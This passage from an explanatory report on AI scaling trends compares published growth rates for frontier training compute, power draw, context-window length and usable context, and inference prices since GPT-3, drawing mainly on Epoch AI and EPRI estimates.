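The slowdown isn't certain. The calculation assumes that a training run keeps the chips and methods it began with, but Epoch AI thinks developers could add newly bought chips partway through with enough engineering work. They could also make up for the lost growth by building larger clusters more quickly or by training one model across several sites.

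### What the figure leaves out

Training compute covers only the training of the released model. It excludes the failed attempts and smaller experiments that, as Patterson and colleagues point out, often precede the final run. In one project they cite, this exploratory work used about as much computing as the final training. Developers rarely report it, so nobody can add it consistently to a chart that goes back to 2020.

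The measure also excludes inference, the computing used when people run a model. Even before chatbots became popular, NVIDIA estimated that inference made up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work. The cost of the final run can therefore be small next to a leading developer's total spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training cost $490 million.

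What counts as training has also become less clear since 2020. GPT-3's training compute was all for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a large amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching goals such as correct answers. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for this stage of Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training.

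If half of Grok 4's training operations came after pre-training, a chart that counted only pre-training would show 800-fold growth since GPT-3, or about 3.7× a year, instead of 1,600-fold. Counting both stages makes more sense for a chart of total training effort, as long as the chart includes a note about it.

### Chips sold and the largest data centre

People often confuse training compute with two measures of computing capacity, which is a speed rather than a total. The table compares their growth:

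| Series | What it measures | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in one run, top five language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Largest data centre | Computing capacity at one site | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| AI chips sold | New capacity added worldwide each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

The chip-sales series measures additions, not the total stock of chips in use. Its growth rate was about 6× in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for computing capacity and NVIDIA's H100 led the market. Capacity now grows much more slowly than training compute, so treating the 2023 rate as current would wrongly make it look faster.

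The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI fitted that rate to only ten records, several of them set by the same sites as they expanded, and simulations that allowed for errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. The series starts with Google's Papillion site, with capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so this line should soon flatten for a while. The data probably miss the largest data centres from before 2024, so the series can't use a 2020 baseline.

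Multiplying the largest site's 3.3× annual growth by the 1.4× annual growth in run length gives 4.6× a year, close to the trend in training compute. The two rates would match if each record run used a steady share of the largest site. However, the figures cover different periods, and the largest data centre doesn't necessarily host the largest training run, because developers can split a site between several jobs or connect several sites for one run.

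If the compute of a frontier run kept growing 5× a year and the computing capacity of new chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5× a year, the ratio of the first to the second would double every year. There is still room for this because leading developers use only part of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend much more on how fast manufacturers can produce chips.

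## Power draw: training runs, data centres and the slowest-growing line

The power draw of the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year, which makes it the slowest-growing of the four quantities. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it, usually from the number of chips.

### Estimating the power of a run

A training run's power draw is

P = number of chips × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × overhead

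A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw for long periods. The overhead covers the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and networking, plus the building's cooling and electrical losses.

Epoch AI bases its server factor on an NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts and each chip at 700 watts, or 5.6 kilowatts for all eight, so the factor is 10.2 / 5.6, or 1.82. For the building, Epoch AI uses a factor that falls from 1.23 in 2009 to 1.08 in 2025. Its formula doesn't adjust for the share of rated power actually drawn, so the result is the draw at full rated load.

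For GPT-3's 10,000 V100 chips, the rated power is uncertain because NVIDIA sold 250-watt and 300-watt versions. The building factor for 2020 works out at 1.12. With the 300-watt version,

P = 10,000 × 300 W × 1.82 × 1.12 = 6.1 MW

and with the 250-watt version, 5.1 MW. Epoch AI's table of power estimates has 4.8 MW.

Real servers draw less power than their rating. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered an eight-chip H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model. Its highest draw was about 8.4 kW, or 82% of its rating, even with the chips almost fully busy. The same percentage would put GPT-3's training run at 4.2 to 5.0 MW, but this estimate is rough because the percentage comes from a newer chip.

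The best-documented run of over 100 MW is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the energy research institute EPRI commissioned from Epoch AI, reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis. At full rated power,

P = 100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 = 138 MW

At 82% of the rating, the run would draw 113 MW. Epoch AI's table lists 110 MW, but the close match may be a coincidence. The table doesn't give chip counts, and 80,000 chips at full power would also draw 110 MW. EPRI instead uses the site's peak capacity of about 150 MW.

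These estimates for Grok 3 differ by less than 0.14 orders of magnitude, which is barely visible on a log chart. Mixing methods is a bigger problem, because dividing EPRI's 150 MW by Epoch AI's 4.8 MW for GPT-3 gives 31-fold growth, while Epoch AI's own two figures give 23-fold.

The overhead factor can cause the same problem. For data centres with newer NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI multiplies 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses, which gives 2.44. The older factors give 1.97. The whole increase comes from the cooling and losses factor, which now describes peak operation. Switching from the older factors to the newer ones partway along the line would accidentally raise the later values by 24%.

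### Power, energy and site capacity

Power and energy need separate charts, as Grok 4's training run shows. EPRI allows about 1,500 watts per H100 in a large cluster, including overhead, so the run's 246 million H100-hours come to roughly 370 gigawatt-hours. The run could have used that energy with 100,000 chips drawing 150 MW for 102 days, or with 200,000 chips drawing 300 MW for 51 days. EPRI could not establish how many chips were online when xAI trained Grok 4, so the energy estimate isn't enough to determine the power draw.

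A single run can't draw more power than its site's capacity, and it usually draws much less. The site may run many jobs at once, and EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers use only about 70% of their rated power on average. Epoch AI's site figures count only IT power, which is the power for computing equipment. To estimate the whole facility's peak power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

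### The published growth rates

| Series | What it measures | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, frontier models | Estimated draw of the top ten models by training compute | 2.1× a year | 2010 to 2025 |
| EPRI, frontier models | Same, for the top five | 2.2× a year | 2018 to 2025 |
| EPRI, supercomputers | Power capacity of leading AI supercomputers | 1.95× a year | Since 2019 |
| Poleg, running maximum | Highest estimated draw of any run to date | About 20× in total | Since GPT-3 |
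| Epoch AI, largest site | Record IT power at one data centre | 2.3× a year | Since mid-2024 |

The trend for frontier models is fitted to 45 models and has a 90% interval of 1.9× to 2.2×. Changing the rule for selecting models affects this trend less than it affects the one for training compute. Epoch AI gets 2.2× with the top five and 1.8× with all notable models. The fit starts in 2010, a weakness for a chart that begins in 2020, but the supercomputer series covers the chart's years and also grows at close to 2×.

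Poleg describes Epoch AI's power estimates as average draw, but Epoch AI's formula calculates draw at full rated power. The chart's note should therefore describe them as draw at full rated power.

The data-centre series starts in 2024, so it needs its own panel. The record for a single site was 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 and about 1,037 MW by November 2026 at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Those endpoints give a 4.4-fold rise over two and a quarter years, or 1.9× a year, which suggests slower growth than the doubling every ten months that Epoch AI reported in September 2026. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its site estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An error of that size in the first value alone could put the annual rate anywhere between 1.7× and 2.2×.

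### Why the record is only about twentyfold

Yearly doubling would give 64-fold growth, compared with Poleg's twentyfold growth. Most of the difference comes from the date of the last record.

Grok 3 has the highest draw in Epoch AI's table, at 110 MW, which is 23 times GPT-3's 4.8 MW. It also fits Poleg's twentyfold total and record of just over 100 MW, though Poleg doesn't name the record holder. According to Epoch AI, Colossus had its first 100,000 H100s in early September 2024, and EPRI dates the end of Grok 3's pre-training to early January 2025. Poleg's line runs to August 2026, but it has probably been flat since Grok 3's release.

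GPT-3 and Grok 3 came out 4.7 years apart, so the yearly growth factor is

23^(1/4.7) ≈ 1.94

Doubling every year over the same 4.7 years would have given 26-fold growth, so the record stayed almost exactly on trend until February 2025. Spreading twentyfold growth over six years gives 1.65× a year, which is too low.

The flat stretch probably reflects missing data. Epoch AI needs the type and number of chips to estimate power, and its entries for frontier models end in April 2025. Grok 4 has no entry, but if xAI trained it on 200,000 H100s, the same formula gives up to 275 MW, or 57 times GPT-3's draw. The solid line should therefore stop at Grok 3, with an index of 23. Shading could show the range up to about 80 in December 2026, the level the index would have reached by doubling every year.

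GPT-3 was also an unusually high starting point, even more so for power than for compute. It drew 11 times as much power as Google's Meena, from four months earlier, but used only 2.8 times as much compute, because OpenAI trained it on a great many chips for a short time. No model in the table drew more power than GPT-3 until GPT-4, which drew 19 MW nearly three years later.

On 1 January 2020, the record for power draw in training belonged to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017. It drew 2.7 MW, although its training used less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. With AlphaZero as the baseline, Grok 3's index would be 41. That baseline is legitimate, but it is an odd match for a compute line that starts from a language model.

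### Why power grows more slowly than compute

A joule is the energy of one watt for one second. The energy a run uses is its power multiplied by its length, and it is also the number of operations divided by the operations the hardware performs per joule. Setting these equal and solving for power gives

power = compute / (run length × operations per joule)

The same relation holds for yearly growth factors:

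power growth = compute growth / (run-length growth × efficiency growth)

Training compute is growing 5× a year, while run length and energy efficiency are each growing 1.4× a year. Power draw should therefore grow about 2.6× a year (5 / 1.4²), or about 0.41 orders of magnitude.

The efficiency figure is uncertain. EPRI estimates that efficiency improved by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, with an interval of 30% to 60%, and by 26% a year across a broader set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. NVIDIA's B200 is about 60% more efficient than the H100 but came two years later, a gain of about 27% a year. If compute grows 4× to 6× a year, run length 1.3× to 1.5× and efficiency 1.26× to 1.4×, the formula gives power growth of 1.9× to 3.7× a year.

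Data centres provide a partial check on the 40%. The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, while the record for power has grown 2.3× a year, which implies that efficiency has improved 1.43× a year. This is encouraging but hardly conclusive, because both series are short and share many of the same sites.

The formula also shows where the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 3 came from:

| | GPT-3 | Grok 3 | Ratio | Growth per year |
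|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,130× | 4.4× |
| Run length (days) | 14.8 | about 120 | 8.1× | 1.56× |
| Operations per joule | 51 billion | 307 billion | 6.1× | 1.47× |
| Power draw (MW) | 4.8 | 110 | 23× | 1.94× |

The table shows that longer runs held down power even more than better hardware did. Operations per joule are calculated from the other three rows, so the table doesn't independently test the formula. The 120-day run length is EPRI's rough estimate for Grok 3, and a shorter run would mean a larger gain in efficiency.

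#### Utilisation and number formats

A training run's power draw depends on how many operations it actually gets from each joule, which depends on utilisation as well as on the chip. A chip still draws a good deal of power while it waits for data, so higher utilisation means more operations for nearly the same electricity. If utilisation improved 1.1× a year, as Epoch AI's small sample suggests, the expected growth in power would fall from 2.6× to 2.3×. EPRI sees no clear trend in utilisation and leaves it out. Any gains are also limited, since a run at 40% utilisation can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

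Number formats have had a larger effect. Storing each number in fewer binary digits (bits) makes it less exact but lets chips do more operations per joule. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the format, so a switch from 16 bits to 8 can raise the compute figure without raising the power. In theory the switch doubles efficiency, but EPRI doubts that developers will get the full benefit, because less exact numbers can make training worse.

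Over ten years, Epoch AI attributes a factor of 12 to hardware efficiency, 8 to lower-precision formats and 4 to longer runs. Together, the hardware and format gains come to 96-fold, or 1.58× a year. Using 1.58× instead of 1.4× lowers the formula's result to 2.3×, much closer to the measured trend. Different start dates could easily explain most of the remaining difference, since the 5× figure for compute starts in 2020 and the fitted power trend starts in 2010.

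Multiplying the number of chips by the power of each gives another estimate of how fast power draw is growing. Chip counts in frontier runs have grown 1.69× a year since 2018. Epoch AI adds that power per chip is rising by only a few percent a year, which would give total growth of about 1.75× a year. But power per chip has risen faster in record runs. The step from a 300-watt V100 to a 700-watt H100 over 4.7 years is about 20% a year, which would give total growth of about 2.0× a year (1.69 × 1.2). The few-percent rate probably describes AI chips in general.

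### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They first fitted a line to the power draw of the top five models, then raised it somewhat to follow the largest runs instead of the average. The raised line puts the largest run at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025.

They then applied the formula above, with a range for each input: 3.6× to 4.9× a year for compute, 1.33× to 1.52× for efficiency and 1.1× to 1.2× for run length. A program drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the growth in power each time. The middle result was 2.6× a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2× and 2.9×. Five years of growth at those two rates reproduces the published range:

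80 MW × 2.2⁵ ≈ 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ ≈ 16.4 GW

So the fourfold spread comes entirely from the growth rate. Uncertainty about the starting value would widen it. Starting from the 150 MW that EPRI gives for Grok 3 would nearly double both ends of the range, although one record run is a poor guide to the trend.

The assumption about run length is more doubtful. EPRI expects runs to lengthen more slowly than before, and because the formula holds compute growth at about 4.2×, this results in faster growth in power. EPRI acknowledges that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead, so it also extends the historical 2.2× trend, which gives the bottom of the range. That seems the safer projection. The forecast doesn't model whether anyone can supply the electricity, and EPRI itself considers the top of the range less achievable.

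At the forecast growth of 2.2× to 2.9× a year from 80 MW, the largest training run would draw about 340 to 570 MW in November 2026. Epoch AI already lists three sites with more IT power than that: New Carlisle with 1,037 MW, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. It is unknown whether any developer has used a whole site of this size for one run.

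The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, enough for the 1 to 2 GW run in the forecast. The 2030 range would require from nearly twice to seven times Fairwater's planned capacity. The plans also imply slower growth than in the recent past, with capacity rising from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW in about a year and a half, or 1.7× a year.

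### A shallow line can still meet a limit first

Power has the shallowest of the four lines, but a line's slope doesn't show how much further a quantity can grow. Every doubling of power needs generators, transformers and grid connections, which take years to build. A training run drawing ten times as much power as Grok 3's would need 1.1 GW, about what New Carlisle could supply today. Another tenfold increase would take it to 11 GW, more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest power plant in the United States can generate, according to Ostrovsky.

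Developers could spread such a run over several sites. Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Sevilla and Troynikov outline a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though they still expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Splitting a run gets around the limits of one power plant or grid connection, but developers still have to find enough electricity for the whole run.

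Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to supply the power forecast for 2030. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay for the power. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, but even the low end of the 2030 forecast would need nearly 30 times as much power.

If power draw hit a ceiling, training compute would grow about 2× a year instead of 5×, because run length and efficiency would each still grow 1.4× a year. Once runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 1.4× a year, from efficiency alone.

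## Context length: advertised windows, usable length and a rate that does not reach back to 2020

Developers publish their models' context windows, so context length does not have to be estimated, as training compute and power draw do. But the best-known growth rate comes from two unusually fast years, and a window measures only how much text a model accepts, which can be thousands of times more than it handles well.

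### Why long inputs are costly

Standard attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so an input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. Filling GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens takes about 2 million comparisons each time the model applies attention. An input of 10 million tokens is about 4,900 times as long and takes 50 trillion comparisons, about 24 million times as many.

Long inputs also fill memory. For every token it has read, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. This store grows in proportion to the input. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a calculation by Magic AI, a start-up working on very long contexts, that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips to hold the keys and values for one user's 100 million tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so that is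 about half a megabyte per token. At that rate, 1 million tokens would fill more than six chips.

Several changes made longer windows practical. With FlashAttention, the working memory that attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length, although Rickard credits FlashAttention with making the computation proportional too. Developers also learned to extend a finished model's window with some extra training on longer texts. Meta made Code Llama, with a window of 16,000 tokens, this way from Llama 2, which had 4,000. Extending a finished model helps because long texts are scarce. Most documents in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens.

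Sparse attention reduces the comparisons themselves, because each token attends to only a selection of the others. Willison (2024), in *Qwen*, reports that it cut the wait for the start of an answer from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Turbo read 1 million tokens. The start-up Subquadratic gives a wait of 10.3 seconds for 1 million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas standard attention would need 16 times as many comparisons. (The Alibaba and Subquadratic models probably differ in size and hardware, so their waiting times are not a fair race.)

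### From 2,048 tokens to 10 million

The table's first two rows and the exact size of GPT-4's window come from Rickard's list of OpenAI models. The other figures, from 2023 onwards, come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Window (tokens) | Index (GPT-3 = 1) | Step from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2,048 | 1 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 4,096 | 2 | 2× |
| GPT-4 (long version) | June 2023 | 32,768 | 16 | 8× |
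| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 | 49 | 3× |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 98 | 2× |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2 million | 980 | 10× |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 4,900 | 5× |

On a log chart, the longest advertised context window rises in steps. Developers set a window size when they release a model, and the record holds until a model with a larger window comes out.

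The steps also depend on what developers choose to sell. Google's *What is a long context window?* announced an early test version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 1 million tokens, up from 32,000 for the previous Gemini, and said Google had tested 10 million in research. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind did not release the 10-million-token version because it cost too much to run. A window the size of Llama 4 Scout's was therefore technically possible about a year before anyone released one.

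### The longest window in late 2026

Llama 4 Scout's context window of 10 million tokens still seems to be the record for a released model. Mirendil (2026), a company that builds tools for AI research, reports that its model Fern can hold up to 10 million tokens, which would tie the record. On 13 November, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as "coming soon".

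Larger context windows belong to research models. SiliconANGLE's May 2026 headline was *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI*, but Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* attributes that length to a research model and calls its production model "1M-Preview". Savant, which the company launched on 2 December, accepts 4 million tokens. Magic AI announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a 100-million-token context window, in 2024.

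Counting Subquadratic's 12-million-token context window would raise the final index from 4,900 to 5,900, which hardly shows on a log chart, but counting Magic AI's 100 million would raise it tenfold, to 49,000. The sensible rule is to count only models that outsiders can use.

Even the 10-million-token window is hard to obtain. *Large Context Window AI Models*, a page on the comparison site LM Market Cap, lists Llama 4 Scout at 1.3 million, presumably because the companies that host it don't offer the full window. The site's longest window is 2 million, for xAI's Grok 4.20. Savant's 4 million may therefore be the most a customer can easily rent today.

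The leading general-purpose models offer context windows of about 1 million tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists 1,050,000 for the OpenAI model, which was released on 17 November. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1 million, according to a November 2026 EconoTimes article about a cloud provider's catalogue. Alibaba's newest flagship also has 1 million, according to the title of TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). All three windows are smaller than the 2 million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro had in May 2024.

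A context window usually has to hold the model's answer as well as the input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the earlier Astra model, the sum of a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. A chart can use either the window or the maximum input, provided that every point uses the same measure.

GPT-3 was the leading language model of its day, so one could fairly compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra instead of the record holder. That comparison gives an index of 513 after six and a half years, about a tenth of the record holder's index, and a growth rate of 2.6× a year.

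Cost is one likely reason for the pause at 1 million tokens, and some developers charge extra for long inputs. Another likely reason is that many tasks don't need a longer window. In tests by Nvidia researchers, regular summaries and keyword search usually matched the results of the full context at a fraction of the cost, according to Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026), which cites an article in The Decoder.

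There is still demand for longer windows. Epoch AI calculates that a model recording its computer work as screenshots would fill 1 million tokens in about half an hour and 10 million in about six hours. It would need 10 billion tokens to remember eight months of such work.

### The 30× rate fails in both directions

Epoch AI collected the context windows of 123 models and kept the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release. Its regression on those models gives growth of 30× a year since mid-2023, with an R² of 0.76 and a 90% interval of 10× to 50×.

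The data run from May 2023 to June 2025, and the rate works badly outside those dates. Projecting it back three years from GPT-4 gives

32,768 / 30³ ≈ 1.2 tokens

when GPT-3 actually had 2,048. Even the low end of the interval gives only 33 tokens, because windows grew much more slowly before 2023.

Projecting forwards also fails. Llama 4 Scout set the record of 10 million tokens in April 2025, and it still stood in December 2026. Growth of 30× a year would have raised it to about 2.9 billion by then, and growth of 10× a year to about 460 million.

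Splitting the record line into periods shows what happened:

| Period | Total growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (May 2020 to June 2023) | 16× | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 to Llama 4 Scout (June 2023 to April 2025) | 305× | 24× | 1.37 |
| Since Llama 4 Scout (to December 2026) | 1× | 1× | 0 |
| GPT-3 to Llama 4 Scout (May 2020 to April 2025) | 4,900× | 5.8× | 0.76 |
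| Whole period (May 2020 to December 2026) | 4,900× | 3.7× | 0.57 |

A chart that starts in 2020 should show growth of either 5.8× a year to April 2025 or 3.7× a year to December 2026, though neither is a steady trend. The 3.7× rate will keep falling for as long as the record stands, and would be about 3.1× at the end of 2027. The 30× rate describes the two years it covers reasonably well, but it belongs on the chart only as a label for those years.

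The context-length and training-compute lines both end flat, but developers may have passed the training-compute record without disclosing enough for anyone to notice. A long context window is a selling point, so a developer that offered a longer one would almost certainly advertise it. The chart can therefore continue the solid context-length line to the present without shading.

### How much of the window a model can use

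A model can accept a long text without being able to use it. nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* gives the example of a model that accepts 1 million tokens but was trained only on sequences of 4,000, so it probably can't use most of its window. The first popular check was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. Most recent models pass easily, but often they only have to match words in the question with the same words in the document.

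Epoch AI used two harder tests to measure usable context length. Fiction.liveBench checks whether a model has understood a story. MRCR hides several similar passages in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a line

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀(input length)

and solved it for the length at which accuracy falls to 80%:

usable length = 10^((a − 0.8) / b)

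It averaged the lengths from the two tests and discarded models that fell below 80% before 50 tokens, since those couldn't do the task at all.

When accuracy falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in length, small differences in accuracy become large differences in usable length. If a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and loses 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase, its accuracy falls to 80% at about 32,000 tokens. If it lost only 5 points each time, it would fall to 80% at 1 million tokens.

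The results bear little relation to the advertised windows:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Usable length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,530 | 1.3% |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout has the longest advertised context window, but by this standard its usable length was less than a quarter of GPT-3's 2,048-token window. OpenAI's o3 handled 270 times as much text as Scout, with a window one-fiftieth the size.

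Epoch AI reports that the usable length of the top models rose more than 250-fold in nine months. Its fitted growth rate is 3,000× a year, with a 90% interval of 200× to 20,000×. The 250-fold figure probably comes from the same fitted line, since 3,000× a year compounds to about 260-fold over the 8.4 months between the first and last scored models. The record usable length rose 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

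Much of that rise depends on the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without which the record would have risen only 21-fold. That model's score is also partly a projection, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens and the best models still scored above 80% at that length. The measure is noisy too. Epoch AI's data include two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro that are both dated 25 March in their names and look like the same model, but one scores 122,505 tokens and the other 13,643.

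The difficulty of the test matters even more. Epoch AI used the easiest form of MRCR, which has one distracting passage besides the right one. With seven distractors, even the June Gemini stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Usable length depends on the task, so a chart of it is hard to interpret unless it names the task.

### Tests that vary only the length

Longer tests are often harder for reasons other than length. A longer story, for example, has more plot to follow. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant text. It tested 18 models on several simple tasks, and accuracy fell as the input grew.

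In one experiment, Chroma hid a piece of writing advice among essays or research papers and asked models about it. The models did well on short inputs even when the question and the hidden sentence shared little wording, but as inputs grew longer, accuracy fell faster for these pairs than for closely matched ones. Adding one similar but wrong sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences than when it left them in order, and Chroma has no firm explanation for this.

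A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past chats. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. Some errors came from models replying that they couldn't tell, which Claude models in particular tended to do.

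Chroma works on retrieval, which means finding relevant passages for a model to read, so it benefits if models handle long contexts poorly. However, it has published its code, and the drop in accuracy between 300 and 113,000 tokens is hard to attribute to the choice of questions, because both conditions used the same ones. The experiments show that accuracy falls with length, but they don't give a usable length to plot.

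### Results for the models of 2026

Many of the available figures for newer models come from Subquadratic, which makes a competing model. *Introducing SubQ* gives scores on MRCR v2, a later version of the test Epoch AI used: 74 for GPT-5.5, 32.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company concludes that rival models break down well before their stated limit of 1 million tokens. The two low scores support that, but GPT-5.5 beat Subquadratic's own production model, which scored 65.9.

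Subquadratic's December figures look better for every model. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several documents, Savant scored 84.5%, GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 82.2% and Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. The inputs in that test are only around 100,000 tokens long, about a tenth of a typical 2026 window. Savant also scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, which extends the needle test with more needles and distractors. That is much better than Llama 4 Scout's result, but the task is easier and the model's maker reported the score.

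Current models can probably use far more text than GPT-4.1 could in 2025, but these scores are not enough to calculate how much more, because none of them comes from repeating Epoch AI's tests at the same 80% standard.

### Which measure to plot

The advertised window is the better choice for a chart that starts in 2020 because it has a clear baseline and a public value for every leading model. Usable length has neither, since Epoch AI's first scores date from September 2024 and it is unknown what GPT-3 would have scored.

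The line should be drawn as steps, with a label such as "Longest context window of any released model (text accepted, not text used well)". It rises from 1 in May 2020 to 4,900 in April 2025 and then stays flat. A thinner line for the leading general-purpose models, ending at 513, would show how far the record is from what most people use.

Usable length belongs in a separate panel that starts in September 2024 and names both tests and the 80% threshold. Individual points would suit it better than a fitted line because the interval spans a factor of 100. If a second panel doesn't fit, a note beside the last step can report that Llama 4 Scout accepts 10 million tokens but reached 80% accuracy only up to 464 tokens.

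## Inference cost: four ways to measure it and why they disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. Most of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts as the price:

| Measure | What it answers | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model | What does a leading model cost per token? | Read the developer's price page at each date | About 11 times lower in March 2026 than for GPT-3 |
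| Price of one unchanged model | Does a model get cheaper after its release? | Follow the same model's price from month to month | Falls about 7% a year |
| Constant-performance price | What does a fixed test score cost? | Find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date | Falls 5× to 13× a year |
| Cost per completed task | What does a finished piece of work cost? | Multiply the price per token by the tokens used, and allow for failures | Rises 3× to 18× a year for the best model, but falls for a fixed standard |

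### List prices

Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, so a chart of list prices needs a fixed mix of the two. Zhu uses three parts input to one part output. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model when it came out in March 2026, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. With Zhu's mix, the price per million tokens is

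(3 × $2.50 + $15) / 4 = $5.63

OpenAI's early price for the largest version of GPT-3 was $60 per million tokens, according to most accounts. The list price of a leading OpenAI model therefore fell by a factor of about 11 from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, or by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year since GPT-3's release.

This series goes back almost to 2020, but list prices don't reflect how much the models have improved. GPT-5.4 can do a great deal that GPT-3 couldn't. The final index also depends on which model ends the series. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model from July 2026, now costs $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens, and GPT-5.4 costs 12.5 times as much. Ending the series with Luna would raise the final index from 11 to 133, but Luna was never OpenAI's best model.

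Tracking the price of one unchanged model keeps the product fixed, but developers seldom change a model's price after release. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found only one such change among the closed models in its data. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% kept the same price. One exception is Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by about 80% three weeks after launch (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

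Buyers usually get cheaper AI by switching to a newer model. A line for unchanged models leaves out that saving. At Zhu's rate of 7% a year, it would rise to only about 1.5 times its starting value after six years.

### Epoch AI's "price of thought"

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, for Epoch AI) is the most detailed study of constant-performance prices. It uses five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it looks for the cheapest way to reach that score, comparing models, settings for how long they reason, and token limits. A model can therefore become the cheapest option by reasoning more briefly or by having a lower list price.

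Prices have fallen 13× a year on average since 2023, but Roodman and Bye find that the rate differs by subject:

| Benchmarks | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor | OOMs per year |
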